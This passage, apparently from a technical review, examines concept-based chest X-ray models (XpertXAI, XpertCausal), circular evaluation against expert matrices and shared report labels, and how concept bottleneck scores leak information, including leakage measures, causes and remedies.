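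XpertXAI's training labels came from the same phrase list as the correct answers. The other two methods had learned to describe X-rays in their own vocabularies and lost points wherever those differed from the list. The evaluation also took the top five concepts from XCBs but only the top two from XpertXAI, so XCBs had more chances to produce false positives. XpertXAI's high score is good evidence that it learned its labels, but weaker evidence for Rafferty and colleagues' conclusion that an expert's list makes a model more interpretable.

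Some concepts are also hard to tell apart from the diagnoses they are supposed to explain. "Enlarged heart" is the only concept for cardiomegaly, which is the medical term for an enlarged heart. "Unremarkable" is the only concept for a healthy X-ray, and "effusion" is one of four concepts for pleural effusion. In these cases, the model's explanation can agree with medical knowledge just because the concept restates the diagnosis.

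For the group's earlier model, described in *Transparent and Clinically Interpretable AI for Lung Cancer Detection in Chest X-Rays* (Rafferty, Ramaesh and Rajan, 2024), a radiologist highlighted key phrases in 100 cancerous and healthy reports. The resulting 28 concepts included "lung cancer", the condition the model was meant to detect. The model's top-scoring concept captured only 27.3% of the concepts in the reports. After the radiologist merged the 28 concepts into six groups, the figure rose to 97.1%.

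Half of the cases in that dataset were healthy, and a model could match most of the healthy reports with the single word "unremarkable", which can inflate its overall score. On the same data, CXR-LLaVA captured 72.6% of the concepts overall but 48.3% on the cancerous half, which implies about 97% on the healthy half.

### How XpertCausal reasons from disease to finding

The head of XpertCausal, a 2026 model by Rafferty and colleagues, works backwards from findings to the diseases that could have caused them. A 1990 system called QMR-DT had already used the same mathematics for general diagnosis, but people had to enter the findings by hand.

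The model is called a *noisy-OR*. In ordinary logic, "A or B" is true if either one is true. In a noisy-OR, any disease that is present can produce the finding, but each may fail to do so. For a finding $c_k$ and a set of diseases $y$, the probability is

$$P(c_k = 1 \mid y) = 1 - (1-\ell_k)\prod_{j:\,y_j=1}(1-\eta_{jk}).$$

Here $\eta_{jk}$ is the strength of the link from disease $j$ to finding $k$, and the leak $\ell_k$ is the chance that the finding appears without any listed disease. The product is the probability that every possible cause fails to produce the finding. Suppose opacities have a leak of 0.1 and links of 0.5 from pneumonia and 0.2 from heart failure (invented numbers). In a patient with both diseases, all the causes fail with probability 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.36, so opacities appear with probability 0.64.

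Bayes' rule turns this around:

$$P(y \mid c) = \frac{P(c \mid y)\,P(y)}{\sum_{y'} P(c \mid y')\,P(y')}.$$

In the earlier heart example, heart failure gave an enlarged heart with probability 0.73, and the leak was 0.10. If 20% of patients have heart failure, a patient with an enlarged heart has it with probability

$$\frac{0.73 \times 0.2}{0.73 \times 0.2 + 0.10 \times 0.8} \approx 0.65.$$

Without an enlarged heart, the probability is about 0.07. XpertCausal does this calculation with all 11 concepts at once, using the encoder's probabilities as evidence. Five diseases have only 32 possible combinations, including no disease, so the program can check every one.

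XpertCausal's explanations depend on the head, unlike XpertXAI's. XpertCausal ranks findings by their log-likelihood ratio, which measures how much each finding favours the predicted disease. In the heart example, an enlarged heart contributes $\ln(0.73/0.10) \approx 2.0$. Ranking findings this way makes XpertCausal's explanations more faithful to the step from findings to diagnosis.

### When the constraint is also the yardstick

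The radiologist's table of allowed links has 11 rows for the concepts and six columns for the diagnoses, including "no relevant finding". The radiologist marked 10 links as strong, 11 as weak and 45 as absent. Training starts from strengths based on this table and adjusts them, but it can't create a link that the radiologist marked as absent.

Rafferty and colleagues then tested what they call "graph faithfulness" by comparing the trained links with the same matrix. For contrast, they trained a second noisy-OR model in which all 66 links were free and started equal. The average link strengths were as follows.

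| Radiologist's category | XpertCausal | Links learned freely |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | 0.7268 | 0.5783 |
| Weak | 0.0953 | 0.3082 |
| None | 0.0000 | 0.0920 |

The program fixes XpertCausal's value at 0.0000, so it isn't a finding. Training explains only part of the gap between its strong and weak links, because the links started from the radiologist's ratings. XpertCausal would already match the matrix before it was trained on any X-rays. Replacing the trained encoder with a random number generator wouldn't change the score, which depends only on the links in the head.

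"Faithfulness" here means agreement with an expert, so it measures compliance with what was built into the model. In the usual sense, links are faithful if the model uses them to compute the diagnosis, and by that standard the free model's links are as faithful as XpertCausal's. Agreement with the matrix also doesn't guarantee that the links are medically right. The matrix is one radiologist's judgement, and it rules out a link between malignancy and consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or cells), although some lung cancers look like consolidation on an X-ray.

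The free model's column is the informative one, because that model was trained without being given which links were strong. Its average weights still follow the radiologist's order, and links the radiologist considered strong have about six times the average weight of those the radiologist ruled out. So the data contain much of the structure in the matrix, and a noisy-OR model can recover it.

The free model also learned some links that make no clinical sense. The heaviest that Rafferty and colleagues report, with a weight of 0.4630, runs from pneumothorax to "unremarkable". Taken at face value, this link means that a collapsed lung makes an X-ray more likely to be unremarkable. Suspicious malignancy and cardiac failure are also linked to "unremarkable", with weights of 0.3374 and 0.2843.

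The wording of the reports may be one cause. A radiologist who describes a pneumothorax may add that the heart is unremarkable, and a phrase search could record "unremarkable" as a finding about the whole X-ray. Rafferty and colleagues conclude more generally that unconstrained models learn correlations specific to the dataset, and that expert constraints are needed to prevent this.

The constraint removes the link but does not change the labels. XpertCausal trains on the same cases, in which "unremarkable" still appears alongside pneumothorax. Without the link, the leak has to account for those appearances. A developer who looked only at XpertCausal's matrix would miss a likely labelling problem that the free model's odd link had revealed.

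The constraint affects the explanations too. A finding with no link to a disease has a likelihood ratio of 1 for that disease, so it contributes $\ln 1 = 0$. When XpertCausal diagnoses cardiac failure and no other disease, only the findings the radiologist allowed can support the diagnosis: an enlarged heart, pleural disease, opacities and an irregular hilum or mediastinum (the central part of the chest). Rafferty and colleagues found that XpertCausal's top-ranked concepts matched the reports better than the free model's when the explanations were short, but slightly worse at five concepts. Both models used the same encoder, so these differences come from how their heads ranked identical scores.

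### Findings and diagnoses from the same report

The concept labels and the diagnosis labels come from the same reports, which introduces a further circularity into every result for XpertCausal, including those of the free model. The phrase rules can be strict or loose. *CoRPA* (2025) describes a similar method for chest X-rays, in which some phrases count only if they appear exactly, while others count if a sentence contains each word of the phrase or a synonym for that word.

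A radiologist might write, "Enlarged heart and pleural effusions, consistent with cardiac failure." The rules would mark the concepts "enlarged heart" and "pleural disease" and the diagnosis "cardiac failure" as present. But the radiologist was making an argument and chose findings that supported the diagnosis. A radiologist who did not suspect heart failure might not have mentioned a slightly large heart, and the rules would then have marked it as absent. The link between findings and diagnoses in the data therefore partly reflects how radiologists write.

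If the radiologist misread the film, the same mistake appears in the concept labels, the diagnosis label and the reference answers used to score the model. A model that learned to reproduce the mistake would score higher.

*Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes a similar problem in diagnostic tests, called incorporation bias, in which the test under study forms part of the standard used to judge it. One study of scans for blocked brain shunts, for example, took the surgeons' decision to operate as the correct answer, but the surgeons had looked at the scans before deciding. This makes a test look more accurate than it is. Graph faithfulness has the same flaw in reverse, because the standard forms part of the model under test.

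The shared reports are a slightly different problem. Alkhattab and Bokhary (2026), in *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis*, distinguish incorporation bias from correlated errors, which arise when a test and its reference standard draw on the same information and so fail on the same cases. They reviewed 44 studies of AI systems that detect inflammation at the root of a tooth. In 33, the correct answers came from people reading the same images as the model, and in another the source could not be determined.

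They also worked out how much this could matter. Suppose a model detects 90% of the lesions that human readers mark, with 2% false alarms, but the readers themselves see only 27% of the real lesions, as one study of cadavers found for single dental X-rays. If the model's answers depend on the disease only through what readers mark, it detects

$$0.90 \times 0.27 + 0.02 \times 0.73 \approx 0.26$$

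of the real lesions. Alkhattab and Bokhary present this as a scenario and not a correction, since a real model could do better or worse. In practice, one commercial dental system had a sensitivity of 92.3% against people reading the same images and 47.9% against three-dimensional scans read separately. The two studies also differed in size, patients and design, so the choice of standard may explain only part of the gap.

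Correlated errors remain even when the readers don't see the model's output, so the correct answers have to come from information that the model didn't use. For a chest X-ray model, biopsies could confirm cancers and heart ultrasound could confirm an enlarged heart. A concept-based model needs such checks on both its findings and its diagnoses, because a shared source can make them appear linked when neither the patient's condition nor the image supports that link.

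### What the gain in accuracy shows

There is still a good case for XpertCausal's constraints. A hospital may reasonably insist that the word "unremarkable" never raise the probability of a collapsed lung, whatever the training data suggest. Forbidding the link between them guarantees this for every patient, which testing cannot do. The guarantee covers only the model's head.

Predictions were also better with the constraints. AUROC rose from 0.763 with free links to 0.797 with the radiologist's matrix, and F1 rose from 0.685 to 0.711. The predicted probabilities also matched the observed frequencies slightly better. On the same data, XpertXAI had an AUROC of 0.736 and a standard network had 0.683. So on these cases, getting an acceptable head didn't require giving up accuracy.

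It is less clear why accuracy improved. The free model can represent everything that XpertCausal can, so XpertCausal's advantage must come from how training went or how well the trained model generalized to new cases. Overfitting seems an unlikely explanation, because the free model had only 66 links and 11 leaks to learn from about 32,000 training cases. XpertCausal also started from the radiologist's ratings, while the free model started with equal links, so the comparison can't separate the benefit of forbidding links from the benefit of a good starting point.

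At most, the gain shows that one radiologist's knowledge helps predict a report's diagnosis phrases from estimates of its finding phrases. It also does not show that XpertCausal reads images more like a radiologist, because XpertCausal uses the same encoder as the free model and receives the same concept scores.

Another possibility is that having fewer links helps, whichever links they are. In *Sparsity is All You Need*, Caranzano, Pancotti and colleagues (2025) tested this in a neighbouring field, using networks that predict disease from gene activity and allow connections only between genes and the biological pathways they belong to. They replaced the real connections in 15 such models with the same number of random ones. The random versions did as well in 12 cases and significantly better in the other three.

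Randomising the pathways also left much of the networks' apparent biological insight intact. In a model that predicts the return of cancer, the 100 most important features included 21 known tumour markers with the real pathways and 20 with the random ones. In a model for Alzheimer's disease, known Alzheimer's genes stood out in both versions. Someone who examined only the versions with real pathways could easily have credited the pathways with these findings.

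XpertCausal might behave differently. Its matrix is small and some concepts nearly define a diagnosis, so removing the link between "enlarged heart" and "cardiac failure" would probably hurt performance. But measuring how much of the gain depends on the radiologist's knowledge would require a comparison with a scrambled matrix that has the same numbers of strong and weak links in random places.

### Comparing with models that cannot reason clinically

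Developers should compare a model's clinical agreement score with the scores of at least two controls. The first is the same model retrained without the constraint, with everything else unchanged, including the starting values. The second is a model that cannot be reasoning clinically, such as one with scrambled links or one that looks up its explanation after making the diagnosis. Any part of the score that these controls can match is not evidence of medical reasoning.

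For XpertXAI, the control is to have the same radiologist also rate the explanations from the two-row table, without knowing which method produced each text. If the table averaged 2.5 out of 3 and XpertXAI averaged 2.8, only the 0.3-point difference would need explaining. X-rays with unusual findings would make the test harder for the table, because it gives every cancer patient the same text.

The control for graph faithfulness is an untrained XpertCausal, which would do about as well as the trained one. The measure therefore provides no evidence about XpertCausal, but it still provides some about the free model, which could have failed. Scrambled controls need repeating because a single random arrangement might happen to be good. Caranzano and colleagues did this for five of their models, training each of 30 random arrangements 20 times.

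## Information hidden in concept scores

A concept score can match the expert's label on every test image and still contain information about something else, which researchers call leakage. Leakage violates premise 2, that a score should add no information about the diagnosis once you know whether the finding is present. Accuracy tests easily miss leakage because they usually round each score to "present" or "absent" before comparing it with the label, and rounding discards any information in the decimals.

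### A perfectly accurate score that leaks

Suppose a patient has a disease $y$ whenever either of two findings is present, so $y = c_1$ OR $c_2$. Half of all patients have the first finding, half have the second, and the two are independent, so three quarters of patients have the disease.

The uncertainty about a yes-or-no fact, called its *entropy* $H$, is 1 bit when both answers are equally likely and 0 when the answer is certain. The entropy of this disease is 0.811 bits. If the first finding is present, the patient certainly has the disease. If it is absent, the chance of disease is 50%, which leaves 1 bit of uncertainty. On average 0.5 bits remain, so the first finding carries 0.811 − 0.5 = 0.311 bits about the disease, which is the *mutual information* $I(c_1; y)$.

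Now suppose an encoder scores the first finding as follows.

| Share of patients | First finding | Second finding | Disease | Score for first finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | present | either | yes | 0.9 |
| 25% | absent | present | yes | 0.4 |
| 25% | absent | absent | no | 0.1 |

At the usual threshold of 0.5, this score identifies the first finding correctly in every patient. A head that only checks whether the score exceeds 0.25 also gets every diagnosis right, without any score for the second finding, so the score carries all 0.811 bits of information about the disease. A clinician would probably read a score of 0.4 as some doubt about the first finding, but every patient with that score lacks the first finding and has the second.

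Parisini and colleagues found something similar in bottleneck models trained on a synthetic OR task with both findings on the concept list. The hard model's scores for the first finding clustered near 0 and 1. In a soft model with $\lambda = 1$, the scores also varied with the second finding and the diagnosis, although concept accuracy was essentially the same. At $\lambda = 0.01$, the scores followed the diagnosis more closely than the finding they were named after.

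### Why joint training rewards leakage

Suppose the concept list contains only the first finding. A clean encoder outputs 0.9 when the finding is present and 0.1 when it is absent, which gives an average concept loss of 0.105 (cross-entropy, in natural logarithms). The leaky encoder's concept loss is 0.207, because 0.4 is less accurate than 0.1 for a patient without the finding. But the leak lets the head reduce its task loss from 0.347 to almost nothing. With $\lambda = 1$, the joint loss falls from 0.452 to about 0.207, so training favours the leak. Training would favour the clean encoder only if $\lambda$ were above about 3.4.

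If the encoder leaks more subtly, outputting 0.12 instead of 0.4, the concept loss barely rises, and $\lambda$ would have to exceed about 60 for the leak to increase the total loss. The head needs a larger weight to separate 0.12 from 0.10, but nobody reading the screen would notice the difference.

A complete concept list weakens this incentive but doesn't remove it. If the encoder detects the second finding poorly, the head can still use the extra information about it in the first score. Parisini and colleagues describe this as a kind of internal error correction.

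### The first demonstrations

In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) tested the knee X-ray model with only one of its ten concepts at a time. For comparison, a head trained on the radiologists' grades for that concept had an error of 0.59 to 0.80, depending on the concept. The jointly trained model had an error of 0.44 to 0.50 with a single concept, close to its 0.42 with all ten. A score labelled as one finding therefore held most of the information the network could use to grade the knee. Margeloiu and colleagues concluded that in joint training "there is no concept bottleneck".

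Sequential training (0.56 to 0.76) and independent training (0.58 to 0.79) gave errors much closer to the reference. This suggested that training the encoder without the diagnosis could be a simple remedy.

Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* that soft concept scores can carry extra information even when the encoder is trained first and frozen before the head is trained on its scores. They asked a model to say whether a handwritten digit was odd or even, using two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5". They removed every 4 and 5 from the data, so both concepts were absent from every image and a head that used only the concepts could do no better than guess. The model was still right 69% of the time.

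The encoder had learned to output "no" for every image, but with varying confidence. The probability reflects how far an image lies from the boundary between "4" and "not 4", so a digit that looks a little like a 4 gets a slightly higher score than one that doesn't. These differences preserve some information about how the digits vary. The "4" score tracked the main direction of variation (a correlation of −0.72), although training had not rewarded the encoder for preserving this information. That direction alone was enough to predict whether a digit was odd or even with 86% accuracy.

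An appendix to *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* shows how leakage can make a model's concepts seem to explain more than they do. On a synthetic task, the true concepts predicted the answer with 74.5% accuracy, a sequential bottleneck model reached 95.9%, and a network without concepts reached 99.3%. The bottleneck model was therefore far more accurate than the true concepts allow, but a developer who compared it only with the network without concepts might conclude that the concepts explained nearly everything.

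In *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models*, Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues (2022) repeated the digit experiment with 3s and 4s removed. Soft scores gave 67.3% accuracy, and rounding them to 0 or 1 lowered it to 50.5%, which is where it should be.

### Measuring leakage

Parisini and colleagues distinguish two types of leakage. In *concepts-task leakage*, a score carries more information about the diagnosis than the true concept does: $I(\hat{c}_i; y) > I(c_i; y)$. In *interconcept leakage*, it carries more information about another concept than the true concept does. This can appear in the other concept's score, $I(\hat{c}_i; \hat{c}_j) > I(c_i; c_j)$, or in its true value, $I(\hat{c}_i; c_j) > I(c_i; c_j)$. Their two scores use scaled amounts of information. Let $R(a) = I(a; y)/H(y)$ be the share of the uncertainty about the diagnosis that knowing $a$ removes,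 and let $Q(a, b) = I(a; b)/\sqrt{H(a)H(b)}$ be the information that $a$ and $b$ share, relative to their entropies. The scores are then

$$\mathrm{CTL}_i = \max\{0,\ R(\hat{c}_i) - R(c_i)\}$$

and

$$\mathrm{ICL}_{ij} = \max\{0,\ Q(\hat{c}_i, \hat{c}_j) - Q(c_i, c_j)\}.$$

The model's overall CTL is the average over its concepts, and its overall ICL is the average over pairs of concepts. Both run from 0 to 1. The formulas set negative values to 0 because a score that is less informative than the true concept points to poor detection rather than leakage.

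In the OR example, the first score has a CTL of (0.811 − 0.311)/0.811, or about 0.62. If the second score has no leakage, the model's average CTL is 0.31. The first score also carries 0.5 bits of information about the second finding, while the true first finding carries none, so the ICL is about 0.41.

The *Oracle Impurity Score*, an earlier measure, looks only at information about other concepts. It trains a small network for each pair of concepts to predict one concept's true value from the other's score. It then compares the networks' accuracy, measured by AUROC, with what the true concepts would allow:

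$$\mathrm{OIS} = \frac{2}{k}\,\lVert \pi(\hat{c}, c) - \pi(c, c) \rVert_F,$$

where $\pi$ is the table of AUROC values and the double bars take the root of the sum of squared entries. Parisini and colleagues found that this score was well above zero even for hard models, which they treat as free of leakage. It also changed a good deal from one run to the next, because each run trains new networks.

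Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, take all the scores together and ask how much they add about the diagnosis for someone who already has every true concept:

$$I(y; \hat{c} \mid c) = H(y \mid c) - H(y \mid \hat{c}, c).$$

The leakage estimate comes from training two classifiers, one on the true concepts and one on the true concepts plus the scores. In synthetic data with controlled leakage, the estimate mostly rose and fell as it should. XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, was the most reliable classifier. A few estimates were negative, which is impossible for a real amount of information.

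The measures can disagree about the same model. They give the following values for the OR example, with ideal estimates and a clean second score.

| Measure | Both findings on the list | Only the first on the list |
|---|---|---|
| CTL (average) | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| ICL | 0.41 | not defined |
| Oracle Impurity Score | 0.38 | not defined |
| Makonnen and colleagues' measure | 0 | 0.50 bits |

The last measure is zero in the first column because the two true findings determine the diagnosis, so the scores can add no information. This measure detects only information from outside the concept list. CTL also detects information that has moved from one listed concept to another, which matters to a clinician who wants to know what a particular score means. But CTL measures one score at a time, so it can miss information spread across several. Its average can also hide a serious leak. If one concept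 in 18 had a CTL of 0.62 and the rest had a CTL of zero, the average would be 0.03.

A low CTL may also mean that the model isn't using its concepts at all. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports a CTL of 0.052 for a standard bottleneck model, 0.098 for a concept embedding model and 0.002 for an energy-based variant. The energy-based variant's CTL is near zero, but it predicts the label from the image instead of from its concepts. Because it fails premise 1, passing a test of premise 2 is little evidence that it is faithful.

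Developers can also test for leakage without estimating information. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes retraining a model after shuffling the concept labels among the images. The shuffled labels keep their usual frequencies and combinations but are no longer related to the image or the answer, so any accuracy above chance must come from leakage. A label-free model, which gets its concepts without human annotation, leaked strongly in these tests because its head could predict the class from continuous scores. Because the test retrains the model, it shows how much a design can leak rather than how much the model in use does.

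### What leakage scores predict

If a head relies on leaked information, replacing the scores with the true concepts should make its predictions less accurate. Parisini and colleagues measured this loss by correcting every score in the full model, then subtracting the model's accuracy from that of a separate head trained on true concepts.

Two of their models, trained on synthetic images of coloured shapes, had perfect concept accuracy and perfect task accuracy. After full correction, one matched the reference head, while the other scored 67 percentage points lower. The only difference in training was $\lambda$, which was 0.1 for the first and 0.01 for the second. CTL and ICL were clearly higher for the second model.

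Across many models, CTL correlated positively with harm, at 0.54 to 0.84 on six synthetic datasets and 0.72 on bird photographs. CTL correlated with harm more strongly than the Oracle Impurity Score did on all eight datasets, and ICL did so on five.

### Causes of leakage

Weak concept supervision is the most obvious cause of leakage. Leakage fell as Parisini and colleagues raised $\lambda$, but it levelled off above zero. At $\lambda = 10$ and above, some models failed to learn the task, and on one dataset leakage rose again.

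Concept scores expressed as logits have more room for extra information than probabilities, and logit models had a higher minimum leakage. Missing concepts also increase leakage, because the encoder can raise accuracy by passing on information that the concept list leaves out. When Parisini and colleagues removed a large share of the concepts from five datasets, leakage rose in 14 of 15 comparisons.

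The fourth cause is a head that is too simple for the task. A linear head adds up the findings, so it can't represent a rule in which two findings matter only in combination. Under joint training, the encoder can work out the combination and build it into the scores. Leakage was higher with such a mismatch in 7 of 9 comparisons, and stronger concept supervision generally did not make up for it. A simple head of the kind Rudin recommends can therefore push part of the reasoning back into the encoder, where people can't inspect it.

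### Leakage in concept embedding models

Concept embedding models give the head a vector for each concept instead of a single number. Training checks the displayed probability against the expert's label but doesn't check the vector directly. The vector can therefore carry any other information about the image, as long as the model can recover the probability from it.

Parisini and colleagues found that these models depend on the extra information. Task accuracy rose and fell with the amount of information about the answer in the vectors, not with concept accuracy. They also cite earlier results on birds, where removing up to 90% of the concepts left task accuracy essentially unchanged, though it should have fallen if the model was reasoning from its named concepts.

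Raising $\lambda$ reduces leakage in a standard bottleneck, but not here. It made the displayed probabilities cleaner but increased the amount of information the vectors held about other concepts. Someone who checked only the probabilities would wrongly conclude that the leakage was gone.

The way developers train these models to accept corrections can also cause leakage. During training, the software randomly replaces some probabilities with the true value, so the head receives the "present" vector for a concept that is present and the "absent" vector for one that is absent. The encoder can learn to put more information about the diagnosis into whichever vector matches the truth, which Parisini and colleagues call *alignment leakage*. A later correction then improves the diagnosis partly because it selects the vector with more information about the diagnosis. They found the effect in one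 synthetic dataset and in bird photographs, but not in skin lesions or two other synthetic datasets.

### "There was never a bottleneck"

In *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) argue that the training objective rewards each of the $k$ concept scores passed to the head for predicting its concept, but doesn't penalise it for encoding other information. In the worst case, a single score could encode the entire image and still satisfy the objective.

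Their remedy, the *minimal concept bottleneck model*, adds the missing penalty. For a yes-or-no concept, the target score is +3 when the concept is present and −3 when it is absent. Training penalises the squared distance between the score and its target, weighted by $\gamma$. If every image with a veil has to score close to 3, the score can't vary much with lesion size. The model also adds random noise to each score, which blurs small differences that the head could otherwise use. The penalty reduces $I(\hat{c}_j; x \mid c_j)$, the information the score carries about the image beyond its own concept.

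Almudévar and colleagues tested this by leaving some known factors off the concept list and measuring how much information the scores contained about them. The first figure in each cell below is the average share of uncertainty about the omitted task-related factors that the scores removed, beyond what the true concepts did. The second is task accuracy.

| Dataset | Standard bottleneck | Light penalty | Heavy penalty |
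|---|---|---|---|
| Objects (MPI3D) | 28.1%, 99.9% | 10.7%, 92.7% | 0.0%, 24.9% |
| Coloured shapes | 18.1%, 100% | 2.5%, 100% | 0.0%, 30.1% |
| Everyday photographs (CIFAR-10) | 18.5%, 73.8% | 18.0%, 72.4% | 17.6%, 70.5% |
| Birds | 3.8%, 77.6% | 3.4%, 78.3% | 2.4%, 73.5% |

The standard models identified the object's shape almost perfectly in the first two datasets, although the listed concepts contain very little information about shape. This accuracy came from leakage, and the heavy penalty removed both the leakage and the accuracy. Standard models also retained hidden factors irrelevant to the task, such as an object's vertical position, which fits the earlier finding that leakage can occur even when it doesn't help with the task.

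With the light penalty, measured leakage on the coloured shapes fell to 2.5%, but the model still named every shape correctly. The concepts alone support only about 30% accuracy, so the scores must still have contained extra information about the shape. The leakage measure did not capture this because it covered only the hidden factors, the colours of the floor and wall. On everyday photographs, even the heavy penalty removed very little of the measured leakage, and it lowered accuracy by about three points. The argument that standard training sets no limit on leakage is convincing, but the proposed limit works much better on simple synthetic images than on photographs.

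### Remedies and what they cost

The most dependable remedy for leakage is to combine hard scores with independent training. Parisini and colleagues treat such models as free of leakage by construction, and the CTL and ICL they measured in them were close to zero.

Rounding may not remove all the hidden information. In the earlier example of heart failure, a score that copied the diagnosis but was labelled "enlarged heart" would match the true finding in 85% of patients. It would carry 1 bit of information about the diagnosis, while the true finding carries about 0.40 bits. An independently trained encoder could partly learn to do the same if other signs of heart failure were easier to see than the size of the heart. Its mistakes would then tend to agree with the diagnosis, and rounding wouldn't remove them. Mahinpei and colleagues also found that a modest number of hard scores for meaningless,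 randomly defined concepts could together carry more information about the digits than one might expect.

Rounding also discards real uncertainty about a concept. Lockhart and colleagues generated a dataset in which the concept was ambiguous for every point in one class, so uncertainty about the concept helped predict the class. Hard scores gave an accuracy of 51.9%. Their alternative runs the encoder many times while randomly switching off some of its neurons, rounds each answer, and averages the votes. This raised accuracy to 95.2% without bringing back the leakage in the datasets they had designed to expose it. By the strict definition, though, the averaged vote still leaks, because the true concept contains no information about how hard it was to detect. A leakage score can't distinguish legitimate uncertainty about a concept from other information hidden in its score.

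Independent training without rounding reduces leakage but can make a model much less accurate. *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (Moreau, Pineau Ferrand and colleagues, 2026) compared it with joint training with a penalty based on CTL. In a test with 15 bird species, accuracy was 66.2% with independent training, 79.3% with the penalized joint training and 91.3% for a network without concepts. On news articles, the three accuracies were much closer, at 97.3%, 97.7% and 98.5%.

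Adding the penalty to their news model cut CTL from 0.279 to 0.075 and lowered accuracy only from 98.18% to 97.97%. They also replaced the linear head with a more flexible one that applies a readable curve to each concept, which reduced leakage by a further 30% in a separate comparison. The low CTL is partly expected, because the model was trained to reduce the same measure used to evaluate it. Better evidence of low leakage is that, of the models tested, only theirs consistently improved when they replaced its concept scores with the true values.

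*Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports that a related penalty reduces leakage without lowering accuracy, even with many concepts removed. But it measures leakage with the Oracle Impurity Score and the Niche Impurity Score, and Parisini and colleagues found both to be high in hard models. In their tests, the Niche Impurity Score also tended to fall as leakage rose.

When the concept list is incomplete, removing leaked information inevitably lowers accuracy, because that information was helping. Almudévar and colleagues argue that this loss shouldn't count against a model, since the remaining accuracy is the part that the concepts can explain. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) argues that some leakage is benign, but Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) prove in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*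 that that paper's conditions don't guarantee safe corrections.

### Little evidence from medical data

Most of these measurements come from digits, synthetic shapes, news articles and birds. The medical evidence is mainly from two sources: Margeloiu and colleagues tested knee X-rays, and Parisini and colleagues used HAM10K, a collection of skin lesions. None of these studies measured leakage in a chest X-ray model, although it could occur in models such as XpertCausal, which passes soft probabilities to its head.

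The skin-lesion dataset contains 6,498 images with 18 annotated features, and the task is to tell benign lesions from malignant ones. CTL had a correlation of 0.49 with the harm done by correcting the scores, its weakest correlation across the eight datasets. This shows a relationship, but CTL would account for only about a quarter of the variation in harm between models. The correlation was 0.41 for ICL and −0.06 for the Oracle Impurity Score.

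The same data show how much accuracy a model without leakage might lose. A head trained on all 18 true features was 99.9% accurate. With eight features removed, it reached 84.0%, roughly the ceiling for a model that uses only the other ten. A soft model that did much better with those ten features would almost certainly be leaking.

Measuring leakage in chest X-ray models would be harder, because CTL assumes the concept labels are correct. Suppose an encoder detects enlarged hearts perfectly and leaks nothing, but 10% of the labels are wrong at random. In the heart-failure example, the true finding carries about 0.40 bits about the diagnosis, and the faulty labels carry only 0.24. CTL would be about 0.16, three times the value that *Measuring What Matters* gives for a standard bottleneck model. Labels taken from radiologists' reports can also cause the opposite error. If the radiologist mentioned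 only findings that supported the diagnosis, the labels carry more information about the diagnosis than the findings do, and CTL could be low even when the concept scores leak.

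## Incomplete concept lists and the defence of leakage

Removing leaked information reduces accuracy when the concept list omits something the diagnosis depends on. Some researchers respond that developers should extend the list or abandon the design, while others argue that developers should keep some of the leakage.

### What completeness requires

A concept list is *complete* if the image adds nothing about the diagnosis for someone who already knows every true concept:

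$$I(Y; X \mid C) \approx 0,$$

where $Y$ is the diagnosis, $X$ the image and $C$ the true concepts. In the earlier OR example, a list with both findings meets this condition. A list with only the first finding misses it by 0.5 bits if the image also shows the second.

Parisini and colleagues suggest a way to check whether a concept list is incomplete. A developer trains several heads on the true concepts, from a linear one to more flexible ones, and trains an ordinary network on the images to see how much accuracy the images allow. If even the flexible heads do badly, the list is probably incomplete. If only the linear head does badly, that head may just be too simple for the task.

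Clinical concept lists rarely pass this check. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) gives three reasons for incomplete lists: annotation is expensive, developers prefer short explanations, and knowledge of the field is limited. All three apply in medicine. The radiologist behind XpertXAI spent only about 20 minutes on its list, and no clinician has time to check hundreds of findings for each patient. In the skin-lesion data, dropping eight of the 18 features made the highest achievable accuracy much lower.

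The field's most popular benchmark, a bird dataset, hides the problem of incomplete concept lists. In its usual version, each species, unlike a disease, has its own fixed profile of 112 attributes, so the true attributes identify the species by construction.

### Grade and metastasis

Parisini and colleagues give the example of a model that recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy. The biopsy shows the tumour's grade, meaning how aggressive it looks under a microscope. Treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread to other parts of the body, but metastasis is not on the concept list.

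Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of the patients have high-grade tumours and all of these need a certain drug. Of the low-grade patients, only the 20% with metastases need it. A model that uses only the grade must give every low-grade patient the same recommendation. Withholding the drug is wrong for 20% of them, which is still better than recommending it and being wrong for 80%. A better encoder wouldn't help, because the grade is already correct.

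Now suppose the biopsy shows tumour cells inside small blood vessels in 75% of the low-grade patients with metastases and 5% of those without. Among 100 low-grade patients, a model that used this sign would recommend the drug for 15 who need it and four who don't. It would miss another five who need it, making nine errors instead of 20.

As in the OR example, joint training could put the clue into the grade score. The encoder might output 0.9 for high-grade tumours, 0.4 for low-grade tumours with the clue and 0.1 for the rest, while the head recommends the drug for any score above 0.25. If a pathologist read the 0.4 as doubt about the grade and corrected it to 0 because the tumour was plainly low-grade, the model would no longer recommend the drug. Correcting the score for all 19 patients would take the drug away from the 15 who need it.

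Parisini and colleagues conclude from their example that the clinician can't meaningfully supervise the model, because its decisions depend on information that the concepts don't show. They also conclude that she can't safely correct a score, because the correction changes the output in ways unrelated to the concept's clinical meaning.

If the biopsy contained no clue to metastasis, leakage couldn't help. The list would even count as complete, since the image would add nothing beyond the grade, but the grade would still be a poor basis for treatment. Completeness depends only on whether the list misses information in the image. Facts from outside the image must come from another source, such as a body scan.

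### The case for benign leakage

Mateo Espinosa Zarlenga, who led the work on concept embedding models, argues the opposite from four premises in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026).

1. Real concept lists are usually incomplete.
2. A large loss of accuracy is unacceptable, even in exchange for better interpretability.
3. With an incomplete list, pure concept scores can't supply the missing information, so an accurate model needs to get it some other way.
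4. The extra information need not make the concept scores less accurate or corrections less useful.

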